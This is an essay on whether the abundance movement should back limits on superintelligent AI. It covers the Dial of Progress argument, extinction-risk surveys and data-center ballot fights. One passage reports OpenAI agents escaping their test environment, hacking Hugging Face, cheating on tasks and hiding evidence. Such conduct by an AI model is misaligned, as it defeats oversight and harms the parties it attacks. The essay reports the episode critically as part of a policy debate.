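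They also count electricity and the internet as normal, though both transformed the economy, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, which they think utopian and dystopian forecasts both tend to assume. They also distinguish what AI can do in a test from how fast hospitals, law firms and factories change the way they work. They expect that change to take decades, which would leave time to notice mistakes and respond. They would therefore rather make society more resilient than try to stop people from building powerful models.

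In July 2026, Persuasion published *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Andrea Miotti, a campaigner who had called in the same magazine for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. The reply calls runaway AI a persistent trope of science fiction, and its subtitle is "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." That is wrong as a matter of law, since many countries banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a person. But such a ban is harder to draft, because a court can't enforce it unless the law clearly defines superintelligence, and it's harder to define something nobody has seen.

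Others deny that the leading companies can build superintelligent AI. Just after Coxon's colleagues backed him in public, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI can't do it. If he's right, a ban on superintelligence would prevent little harm. But he also says in the title that the attempt could still do damage, so his view is compatible with other AI rules.

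Neil Chilson is the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which wants AI included in the abundance agenda. In Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, he criticizes the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips without oversight and to make AI research a crime. They also want an international coalition to destroy rogue data centers, by sabotage if necessary. Reason summarized the book as "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress."

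Someone can reject this extreme proposal and still support safety tests or a court's power to stop a reckless developer, as Wiener does. The severity of a remedy also doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to the problem, Bensinger, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues give a reason to think AI might not be normal. They argue that once people automate a mental task, computers usually end up doing it far better and faster than any human. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. If research or military planning went the same way, institutions might have very little time to adapt. A skeptic can reply that Go, unlike most of the economy, has fixed rules and a clear winner.

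Anthropic's Dario Amodei is less pessimistic but also rejects the comparison with ordinary inventions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says he and others long suspected that AI would be one of the rare technologies that reshape all of policy, and compares it to nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution. Of these two comparisons, only the one with nuclear weapons supports special rules. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the other, because the industrial revolution took decades and governments wrote factory laws along the way.

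Amodei also sells AI, and many critics suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful or to get competitors banned. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers them with a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. He adds that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

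An earlier and larger survey by the same researchers found a median estimate of 5 to 10 percent, depending on the question's wording, and an average between 15 and 20 percent. The average is higher because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Neither survey can establish the true probability, since the respondents have never seen a superintelligence, but the results make it hard to dismiss the worry as marketing.

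### What the events of 2026 add

Much of the skepticism based on what AI couldn't do is out of date. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, recalls that in 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, in 88 hours. That result makes it very hard to believe that AI is mostly hype. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is largely about how slowly institutions change, because a mathematician can check a proof without any institution changing.

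The break-in at Hugging Face is more relevant to them. In Thompson's account, OpenAI's agents coordinated to escape their test environment and hack the site, exchanging tens of thousands of messages about how to do well on their tasks, cheat, hide what they were doing and erase the evidence. The episode counts against the idea that AI is just a tool, like electricity, and that people alone decide what it does.

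It also partly fits the other side's view. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, which is far less serious than trying to take over, and people could read the messages afterward and work out what had happened. That is how people usually learn to make a technology safer. But a more capable system might not leave such a clear record.

Less dramatic problems are growing too. In mid-November Zvi Mowshowitz noted another weekly rise in cyber incidents. Most of the organizations involved insisted that nobody had attacked them. AI had overloaded some systems, and others had crashed because their owners had to install security fixes so quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect problems like these, though they are arriving faster than a forecast measured in decades might suggest.

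How much time people will have depends mostly on whether AI speeds up its own development. In September Ramez Naam gave Smith's readers several reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion was close. He argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement should add less speed than the last, and that going faster would take exponentially more computers and money. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

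Later evidence counts against the last claim. In November METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported on Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain an acceleration in late 2025, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Smith warns that the report relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of ability, so outsiders have to take some of it on trust.

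Naam's argument about diminishing returns has held up better. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has sped up, but find that each unit of it takes more resources than the one before. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. OpenAI's data also show that AI can't yet fully automate even some of the smaller research tasks.

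Patel expects the opposite. He argues that AI improves very quickly wherever a computer can check its answers and let it practice thousands of times, and he thinks AI research is enough like mathematics for AI to improve quickly at it too. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but he says they also might not.

After this year, it is hard to defend the claim that AI is too weak to be dangerous. It is still plausible that AI will improve slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes, and Frazier's argument needs only that. But well-informed people disagree about this forecast, and it is much less certain than anything the case for building apartments relies on.

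### How the movement's organizations have responded

Abundance organizations have no common position on whether to include AI in their agenda. In *Abundance of what?*, Lindsey (2025) counts 15 organizations represented at the movement's most recent annual conference. The New Republic found about as much on AI as on housing in the Abundance 2025 schedule, though energy got more time than either. The featured speakers included Dean Ball, who wrote President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia sent its director of infrastructure policy.

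Marshall Kosloff, who emceed the event, later recalled that when someone asked for the abundance line on AI, he answered, "We want nothing to do with that." In the April essay, Frazier had named Kosloff as a notable supporter of abundance thinking just before applying that thinking to AI. When Kosloff told the story on a podcast, his guest Austin Ahlman, of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, replied that this was "nowhere close to where the status quo is". The schedule supports Ahlman, but it shows only which topics the speakers discussed. A session on AI could be about getting permits for power lines, using chatbots in government offices or preventing a catastrophe.

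Inclusive Abundance has been more welcoming to AI. In its report on the state of the movement, the group made AI one of five core policy areas and left out transit, which it promised to add in 2026. It also asked AI and energy experts to cooperate because AI will need so much power. AI is clearly part of the group's agenda, but that doesn't show what the group thinks of a limit on superintelligence, since someone could want both more electricity for AI and safety tests for the largest models.

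The Abundance Institute's position is clearer, since it encouraged the White House to try to override all state AI regulation by executive order. The Foundation for American Innovation is probably on the same side. Ball works there now, and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office and has strongly promoted AI, used to work there. But think tanks employ people who disagree, so these staff ties don't establish the foundation's policy.

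The split may partly stem from which problem first bothered people. The Niskanen Center's *Abundance of what?* distinguishes the abundance movement from an overlapping "progress" movement that makes similar arguments in language more familiar to the right. Brink Lindsey, who wrote the essay, traces the progress movement to disappointment with slow technological change after the 2008 financial crisis. He quotes the investor Peter Thiel's complaint, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." Someone who has spent fifteen years complaining about stagnation probably sees AI as very good news and would find a proposal to stop it hard to accept, while someone who joined because of high rents has less reason to care either way.

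The Niskanen Center published a plan in June 2024 for building an "abundance faction", and The New Republic describes the aim as a broad bipartisan coalition. A coalition like that can more easily keep people from both backgrounds if it takes no position on superintelligence. That is a reason to avoid the subject, whatever the Niskanen Center itself thinks about AI.

### Where the writers and groups stand

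Smith's position changed a lot in three years. In 2023 he endorsed Andreessen's manifesto. After Coxon resigned, Smith wrote in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that "we need to make skeptics properly scared" and that China needed to be scared too. He had noticed that researchers had been quitting over safety for years, from Geoffrey Hinton at Google in 2023 to Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI in 2024, without attracting much attention.

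Four days later, in *Roundup #88*, Smith (2026) sorted the opponents of a slowdown into five groups: the Trump administration, investors, people worried about China, progressives who still believed that AI doesn't work, and the libertarians and techno-optimists who object on principle to regulating technology. Smith had called himself a techno-optimist in 2023, though he never held that principle in its pure form. His later doubts about the focus on an intelligence explosion concern which danger deserves attention, and he hasn't returned to the manifesto.

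| Person or group | Statement or action | Position on AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Frazier | Wants fewer state procedures and a federal framework | Inclusion | Frazier |
| James Pethokoukis | Criticizes bans on superintelligence | Inclusion | Pethokoukis |
| Abundance Institute | Urged the White House to override state AI rules | Inclusion | The New Republic |
| Inclusive Abundance | Lists AI among five core policy areas | Inclusion, but unclear on limits | The New Republic |
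| Foundation for American Innovation | Employs the author of Trump's AI Action Plan | Probably inclusion | The New Republic |
| Marshall Kosloff | "We want nothing to do with that" | Avoidance | The New Republic |
| Noah Smith | Wants skeptics and China to be properly scared | Leans toward the exception | Smith |
| Matthew Yglesias | Published a plan to prevent a rush to self-improving AI | Accepts the exception | Yglesias |
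| Derek Thompson | Asks whether the fears are justified and what to do | Undecided | Thompson |

Thompson is exasperated mainly with the companies. He describes AI leaders who sign letters asking for a slowdown and then go back to work on stronger models. In July more than 1,000 people, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed one such letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Thompson imagines a future species studying these letters the way investigators studied the messages from OpenAI's agents, and concluding that the humans were "delusional, misaligned". His criticism suggests he could come to support a binding limit, although The New Republic describes him as an enthusiast who wants to win skeptics over to the technology.

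Klein, his co-author, is harder to place. The New Republic reports that he wanted the abundance project to repair relations between progressives and the technology industry, which fits the hopeful opening of *Abundance*. This doesn't put him in the inclusion camp, because someone can hope for shared wealth from AI and still fear a superintelligence. Even Yudkowsky's institute would presumably welcome that wealth if AI could produce it without causing human extinction.

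Housing groups have practical reasons to stay out of the AI debate. SB 79 passed the California Senate by a single vote, and Wiener lost some of his own supporters over AI. A group that needs every available vote for apartments would risk losing some by announcing any position on superintelligence. California YIMBY did endorse California Forever, a plan by wealthy technology investors to build a new city between Sacramento and San Francisco. A housing group doesn't need a view on AI to support a new city, though The New Republic may be right to treat the endorsement as a sign that abundance groups are drifting toward the technology industry.

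## The argument that a narrow exception for AI cannot hold politically

A housing group can avoid losing votes over AI by not mentioning it, but people who campaign for apartments and against superintelligence can't. Some of their natural allies think the combination is self-defeating because they expect voters to overlook that the warning is only about AI. Someone who keeps hearing that a new technology might kill everyone may conclude that new things are dangerous, and bring that attitude to the next hearing about a power line.

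Mowshowitz set out this argument in June 2023, although he only partly accepts it. He was trying to explain why two people he admired, the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, had just dismissed warnings about AI with arguments he found bizarrely poor. He guessed that they were judging the warnings by their political effect rather than their truth. He called the view of politics behind such judgments the Dial of Progress.

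### One setting for everything

The dial sets how freely people may build and invent anything, from apartments to AI. Turning it up also brings more accidents and lost jobs, while turning it down makes life feel safer and protects incumbents. The argument then runs:

1. The best policy would be freedom almost everywhere, with a careful exception for anything that could cause extinction.
2. Public debate can't carry that much nuance. People hear a warning about AI as a vote against progress in general.
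3. The warning therefore strengthens restrictions everywhere, including on homes and power plants.
4. The resulting AI rules are bad too. They favor insiders and burden everyday uses of AI while missing the real danger.
5. Anyone who wants a good future should therefore defend all progress in public, and work on extinction risk quietly with experts and officials.

Steps 3 and 4 are separate claims. Large companies could capture an AI law without preventing any apartments from being built, and a well-drafted AI law could still turn people against nuclear reactors.

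The dial is different from the techno-optimist's fallacy, though a commenter on Yglesias's newsletter, Slow Boring, treated them as the same thing. The fallacy is a mistake about technology, while someone who believes in the dial may know that some inventions are bad and still think voters can't tell them from the good ones.

Mowshowitz's main comparison is with Covid, when he thinks governments should have weighed each measure by its physical effects and adapted as they learned more. Instead, most of the public argument was between people who always wanted more restrictions and people who wanted normal life back. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed deliberately infecting young people to reduce the total harm, and Mowshowitz reads Cowen's response as an explicit case of dial thinking. He adds that many people later concluded that sensible restrictions would have been worthwhile,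 but that they should have opposed the ones on offer.

He also describes exceptions, such as the advice on masks, surfaces, outdoor gatherings and singing, which became somewhat saner over time. He credits the people who kept insisting on the details. One reader drew a harsher lesson from masks, that elites assumed the public couldn't handle nuance and so never gave it the chance. Officials could have said that supplies were limited and health workers needed masks most. Instead, they said that masks didn't work, then that they did.

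In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, the AI researcher and investor Aschenbrenner makes a similar point by comparing AI to Covid. He recalls two loud camps, "lockdown forever" and "let 'er rip", and a handful of influential people who found a third course, which was to produce vaccines as fast as possible and rely on masks and voluntary distancing until they arrived. He wants the same for AI, with a crash program of safety research. Lind (2026), on the other side of the debate, revived the comparison in September in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*.

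Covid is decent evidence that public argument can be crude, but it is weaker evidence for step 3. Masks, school closures and travel bans were all responses to one disease at one time, so it isn't surprising that people's views on them moved together. Housing and frontier AI have much less in common.

### What Mowshowitz offered the other side

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the model is incomplete but that something like the dial exists in practice. If there were only one dial, he would turn it up despite the danger from AI, and Hanson would turn it to the maximum. Hanson expects machines very different from us to succeed biological humans, and regards them as our descendants. Mowshowitz originally described this as expecting human extinction but changed the wording after Hanson objected in the comments. They still disagreed about how different the machines' values would be.

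The post ends with an offer to people who believe in the dial. Besides asking both sides to put more effort into housing and energy, Mowshowitz suggested several other trades:

- Both sides could discuss honestly whether the dial exists and what would change their minds. If voters ignore nuance, a nuanced discussion costs nothing.
- The worriers could concentrate on AI companies and government officials rather than the general public, in return for private support.
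- They could ask for slowing down less and for equal investment in safety more. Geoffrey Hinton had suggested matching every dollar spent on making AI more capable with a dollar spent on keeping it from killing people.
- Opponents who were tired of the subject, as Cowen said he was, could decline to discuss extinction in public instead of making arguments they knew to be weak.

Mowshowitz also posed a case in which none of this helps. He supposed there was strong evidence that Covid had a 50 percent chance of mutating into something that could end humanity unless the world suppressed it. Slightly stricter rules would barely change the odds, and only a bold research program combined with real suppression would work. General alarm would bring the harms of restriction without the protection. He asked what a person who knew this should have done, but didn't answer.

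A reader warned Mowshowitz that a mass movement against AI might arise whether or not the experts wanted one, and that it would make trades like his on housing and energy harder. That is roughly what happened. Coxon's resignation alarmed a huge audience, and both sides now fund election campaigns. Mowshowitz has kept up his half of the trade through Balsa.

### What Cowen has written

Cowen's own columns support step 4 much better than step 3. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) argued that a pause would politicize AI, and that once politicians had polarized the issue, they might extend the pause indefinitely. In a podcast a month later, which he summarized in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he said people worried about AI were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that was far from certain.

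Cowen's *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, one of the pieces that puzzled Mowshowitz, appeared in June 2023, after the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Cowen predicted that the word "extinction" would hand the subject to national security officials, who would want American AI to advance faster because their priority is to defeat foreign rivals. He also complained that the signatories had no policy recommendations and came mostly from the West Coast. He wondered where the community bankers and car dealers were, since members of Congress would notice their absence.

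This argument is that warnings about AI backfire on AI policy. Cowen doesn't mention housing or energy in the column. He also rejects the statement for the simpler reason that he doesn't think AI's current path poses an extinction risk. In an interview quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he says he has "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world".

Cowen explains his view most fully in a March 2023 essay, later reprinted in The Free Press. Nobody foresaw the long-run results of the printing press or fossil fuels at the start, so he recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He thinks long arguments about AI drift toward predicting doom because destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything holds together. He anticipates the objection that nobody should board a plane without knowing whether it can land, and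 replies that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so nobody can stay on the ground. He adds that waiting could mean getting a Chinese version of the same problem. He has nonetheless funded some research on making AI safe.

The argument's weak step is inferring a low probability from ignorance. "AI causes extinction" covers many specific scenarios, and their combined probability need not be low even if each one is unlikely. If nobody can foresee the future, nobody can rule out a 10 percent risk. But Cowen seems to believe this argument, and sincere doubt about the danger would explain why he rejects the warnings without any theory about voters.

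Cowen's later writing also fits the dial badly. In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he calls for a mix of "not entirely consistent ideologies". He wants faster technology and capitalism, but also some of the old antiwar suspicion, because he fears what a government with the most powerful AI might do. Those views need at least two settings on the dial. He also signed a statement, discussed on a Cato Institute podcast, that calls for "incentives, guardrails and institutions" to steer AI. The statement is mainly about jobs and the economy, but he probably would not have signed it if he thought every call for guardrails endangered progress.

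More recently Cowen has challenged people worried about AI to make predictions that others could invest in. His challenge is about whether they are right, rather than whether they should speak. Yglesias (2026) replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the advice he gets from safety people is mostly bullish, and that "buy Nvidia" worked out well for him.

None of this can quite refute Mowshowitz, because his theory is that Cowen leaves things out in public. Mowshowitz reports that Cowen speaks more directly in person. When a commenter pointed out that Cowen makes careful distinctions about immigration and the competence of government, Mowshowitz answered that the theory allows some nuance where going too far would cause a backlash. With that allowance, the theory fits nearly anything Cowen could publish. Another commenter suggested ordinary motivated reasoning, an explanation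 that needs fewer assumptions.

### Andreessen's own exception

In 2020 Andreessen published "It's Time to Build", an essay that attacked America's failure to build things, including homes. Two years later his town, Atherton, California, considered a plan to allow some apartments, which would have rezoned nine lots for 137 homes, according to Postrel (2022), in *Marc Andreessen’s Housing NIMBYism Is Losing Ground*. Fortune (2022) reported that Andreessen and his wife, Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen, signed an email declaring their "IMMENSE objection" and saying the plan would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values" and bring noise and traffic. Postrel thinks his wife probably wrote the email, and Andreessen did not respond to Fortune's questions. According to Fortune (2023), Atherton later rezoned one site for up to 16 units but dropped nearly all the other multifamily zoning from its plan.

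A reader asked Mowshowitz how his model could explain Andreessen writing the essay but opposing the apartments. It can't easily, because someone with a single attitude toward all building would have welcomed the apartments or never written the essay. Andreessen apparently had at least two attitudes, and another commenter said most people do too, pointing out that the public supports regulating superweapons and doesn't consider them "progress".

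The Atherton example is also uncomfortable for supporters of the AI exception. Econlib remarked that saying the country needs far more housing, but Atherton is the wrong place for it, would not be a satisfactory defense. "Build everything except superintelligence" has the same form. The two differ in how many other people could use the same excuse. Every homeowner can cite traffic and property values, and if all of them succeed, nobody builds anything. Very few technologies face a serious argument that they could kill everyone. The AI exception stays narrow only if its supporters insist on an argument of that kind and stop accepting lesser complaints about AI as substitutes.

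Several readers of the original post thought the dial was partly a self-fulfilling belief. If enough people treat every limit on AI as an attack on progress, anyone who wants a limit has to find allies among people who dislike technology, and the two causes merge. The dial loses its power if enough people refuse to act this way. This seems right, and it makes the few people who publicly hold both positions more important than such a small group would usually be. It also means evidence from 2023 may not describe 2026.

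### What laws and governments have done

California enacted Wiener's housing law, SB 79, and his AI law, SB 53, within weeks of each other in 2025. The same legislators and governor loosened rules on housing and tightened them on AI. This is hard to reconcile with a version of the model in which no exception can survive, but it is weaker evidence against a version in which AI warnings make housing reform a little harder. SB 79 might have passed more comfortably if Wiener had never worked on AI, and its margin was so thin that even a small loss of support could have defeated it. SB 53 is also a mild law, and nobody has tried to pass a housing reform alongside a ban on superintelligence.

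The Trump administration is a second case. It first removed safety-testing requirements for AI. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the administration then opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos, a model skilled at finding ways to attack software, from about 50 companies to 120. In the same year, it waived the Jones Act for energy cargoes. A government can evidently oppose wider access to one AI model and still favor deregulation.

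Later events involving a related model, Fable 5, give Cowen's step 4 some support. Officials believed that users had partly broken its safeguards, which Anthropic disputed. The government ordered the company to withhold the model from anyone who wasn't a US citizen, and the only practical way to comply was to withdraw it for everyone. Cowen, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, wrote that such moves could cripple AI progress. A targeted restriction had become a general one, and it came from officials concerned with security, as he had predicted in 2023. But he had expected those officials to speed AI up. The damage also spread to other users of AI, not to builders of homes or power plants.

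Cochrane, the economist interviewed on the Cato podcast, says vague fears have done harm before, by stopping nuclear power for a generation and keeping genetically modified food out of Europe. Both examples are good reasons to worry about badly designed AI rules. But they are evidence against the idea that regulation of different technologies rises and falls together, since American farmers adopted modified crops during the same decades in which the country nearly stopped building reactors. Neither Cochrane nor Cowen names an AI rule that led to tighter rules on anything else.

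In *AI #132 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that the Cato Institute's standard arguments against regulation are mostly correct in most contexts, and that regulation typically favors big companies. He objects to applying the second point to AI rules that cover only the largest models, since those rules leave small developers alone.

### Whether attitudes move together

Surveys give some support to the idea that people's views of AI follow their views of technology in general. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyzed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to a question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity. The best predictor of their answers was whether they thought science and technology make the world better. In the group of ten countries that includes the United States, a person one standard deviation more optimistic about science than others in their country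 was about 14 percentage points more likely to view AI favorably.

A general attitude to technology therefore carries over to AI, but it leaves much of the variation in people's views of AI unexplained. Flanders and Nungsari built a statistical model from hundreds of survey answers. Given one person who viewed AI favorably and one who didn't, the model identified which was which about 77 percent of the time. Without the question about science, it still did so 75 percent of the time, partly because other answers carry some of the same information. They also sorted people into eleven groups by their wider values, such as those on religion, family, politics and trust, leaving out their views on AI. The share who viewed AI favorably ranged only from 49 to 62 percent across the groups. Group membership accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation, so people with similar values disagreed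 about AI almost as much as strangers do.

In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) report a similar finding from a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults. Concern about AI was associated with general views on whether to innovate freely or wait until a technology looks safe. This is close to what Mowshowitz means by a dial, though concern about AI isn't the same as support for a law.

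The research on laws is more encouraging for people who want a narrow exception. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) traces support for legal requirements mainly to people's judgment of whether existing EU rules go far enough, rather than directly to ideology. If that holds elsewhere, at least some voters are doing the kind of thinking that step 2 rules out.

Data centers are the closest thing to a test of this argument because they involve both AI and construction. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) describes public opinion on them as conditional acceptance, shaped by local costs and benefits. Voters can oppose a data center over electricity bills without having any view on superintelligence, so the industry's heavy losses in local ballot measures this November don't necessarily show that fear of AI is turning people against construction.

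None of these studies compares the same people's views on AI rules and on new housing. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that views on one affect views on the other, which is what the argument claims. A better test would be to show some people a warning about AI, show others nothing, and then ask both groups whether they support new apartments and power lines.

### How large the spillover would have to be

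The single-dial claim is about the cost of restrictions spreading elsewhere, which is one term in the cost-benefit rule for restricting a technology. In the invented starting case, the restriction is worth 10 units (years of the world's current output), delay costs 5 and spread costs 2. The restriction passes as long as spread costs less than 5.

Suppose an AI restriction made people more hostile to building in general, and this lowered world economic growth by 0.1 percentage points a year for fifty years. Output would be 0.1 percent lower in the first year, 0.2 percent in the second and 5 percent in the last. The total loss would be about 1.3 years of output at today's level.

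| Growth lost each year for 50 years | Cost of spread | Total cost of restricting | Verdict against a benefit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1.3 | 6.3 | Restrict |
| 0.2 points | 2.6 | 7.6 | Restrict |
| 0.4 points | 5.1 | 10.1 | Don't restrict |

A loss of 0.4 points would be enormous. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), Cowen expects AI to raise growth only from about 2 percent to 2.5 percent, so the spillover would have to cancel most of that gain for half a century. His forecast also implies a smaller loss from delay. Postponing an extra half point of growth by five years leaves output about 2.5 percent lower afterward, a total loss of roughly 1.3 units over fifty years instead of 5.

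Cowen could reply that restrictions accomplish little anyway. Asked in the summer of 2026 what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much". If he is right, the rule's benefits shrink too, and a restriction could fail even without spillover. But this objection is different from the dial argument, and it fits poorly with his fear that one export order could cripple progress.

The spillover could even be a benefit. Balsa's work against the Jones Act depends on donations from readers of a blog that is mostly about AI, so in that small case worry about superintelligence has funded advocacy for deregulation. California's experience suggests a figure near zero for a law as mild as SB 53. For a ban won by a mass movement, 2 units might be too low, because the ban's supporters would include many people who dislike technology generally.

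## Critics on the left and the dispute over data centers

Supporters of the AI exception also face critics on the left, who usually complain that the abundance movement is too friendly to AI companies. In early 2026, The New Republic argued at length that abundance groups depend on donors and sponsors with ties to AI, and that the data center boom contradicts the movement's main claim, that America has made building too hard. It also pointed out that towns now fight data centers with public hearings, air-quality rules and lawsuits, which abundance writers tend to treat as obstacles.

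### What the donors want

The abundance movement has other donors besides Coefficient Giving and Patrick Collison, who back a $120 million abundance fund. John Arnold, a former energy trader whose foundation often pays for abundance work, joined Meta's board to advise the company on energy for data centers. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, financed Renaissance Philanthropy, another early funder. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose funders include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, sponsored the movement's 2025 conference. Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman who lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle, now runs a new group that supports the agenda.

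These ties are a poor guide to what a group will say about AI. Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of AI safety work. The Argument takes money from Arnold, Collison, Coefficient Giving and Tyler Cowen's grant program, but it published Kelsey Piper's demand that governments regulate the people racing to build superintelligence. The New Republic itself praises several of the magazine's articles about the AI industry.

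AI companies and their investors also disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president funded much of the network that wants light rules. Anthropic, by Gage's count, gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind the network that wants stricter rules.

The charge is more plausible for data centers than for AI models, because companies that disagree about safety laws all need computing power. A 6,400-megawatt site under construction in Texas will mostly serve Anthropic, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). A donor with money in AI therefore has a reason to want faster construction, whatever they think of the models. But donors also choose groups that already agree with them. A group that changed its position on data centers after receiving the money would be better evidence of influence, and The New Republic doesn't name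 one.

### Whether the boom shows that America can build

The New Republic says the data center boom "clearly shows that we can build", or at least that giant corporations can. But the same article says residents are using hearings and lawsuits to block or delay data centers worth tens of billions of dollars. It acknowledges that apartments, power lines and data centers face different rules.

Abundance writers can reply that builders differ in how much delay they can afford. The developer in Lafayette spent twelve years on 315 apartments. A company racing to train AI can outbid others for land, hire more lawyers and put its own power plant on the site. On this view, the data center boom shows which builders can get past the veto points, and few of them are apartment developers.

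The magazine also cites Wall Street Journal reporting that data centers are driving up land prices and leaving less land for housing. Abundance advocates might want to build both, so this is a conflict for them. It is a weaker objection to looser zoning, because a city that allows taller buildings needs less land for each home.

The boom also looks less secure than it did early in the year. In September the governor of Texas told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity.

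### The gas turbines near Memphis

The New Republic's main example of building without bottlenecks is Colossus, Elon Musk's xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the magazine, xAI started operating there without going through the permitting process, "potentially illegally", and polluted a community that already had bad air. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and some city council members knew nothing about the company's operations.

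A lawsuit over a newer data center lets us check the general point, though not those details. Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, power it. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) reported that the NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 over the danger to a nearby, predominantly Black community. The complaint says that xAI installed turbines without air permits between August and December 2025, and that there were at least 27 by April. Together they could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog.

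xAI had an answer. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no permit. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than twelve months. The NAACP replied that each one weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). The Justice Department took xAI's side. DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reported that the Pentagon called the data center critical to national security and disclosed that the military had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to fire thousands of missiles in the war with Iran.

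On October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines don't count as mobile and that the regulator's opinion didn't bind the court, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. She did not decide whether xAI is liable or how much harm the turbines have done.

The Southaven case supports part of the left's criticism. Noah Smith's replacement for NEPA depends on an agency that decides quickly and well. In Southaven, an agency made its decision before the turbines went in, but a judge later rejected its main reason, and residents had to sue to get that ruling. Any plan for faster approvals needs a way to correct an agency's mistakes.

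But the lawsuit also differs from the ones abundance writers complain about most. A typical NEPA case is about whether an agency studied a project thoroughly enough. The NAACP is suing under the Clean Air Act, which requires permits and pollution controls and would still apply if Congress repealed NEPA. Someone can therefore want fewer lawsuits over environmental reviews and still want xAI to control its smog.

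### How data centers lost at the ballot box

In November, voters sided against data centers on 40 of 41 local measures. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that four Ohio cities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio communities banned data centers outright. One of the five was Piqua, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center. Its voters also recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the project.

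Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 46 of 47 measures. His count probably differs because his tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), also includes general voter-approval rules that residents wrote to stop a data center. About 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, and 73 percent chose the more restrictive side.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for the restrictive side |
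|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, requires a very large data center to post a bond before it can get a tax break. It passed with 87 percent.

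The general rules had the least support, but they should worry abundance advocates most because they can also apply to factories, power plants or large housing projects. Lundry explains that Sprigg Township, Ohio, had to adopt zoning before it could influence plans for a data center on the site of an old power plant. The zoning measure passed with 53 percent of 627 votes. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on big developments, and a community in Wisconsin requires one for any development that costs more than $450 million.

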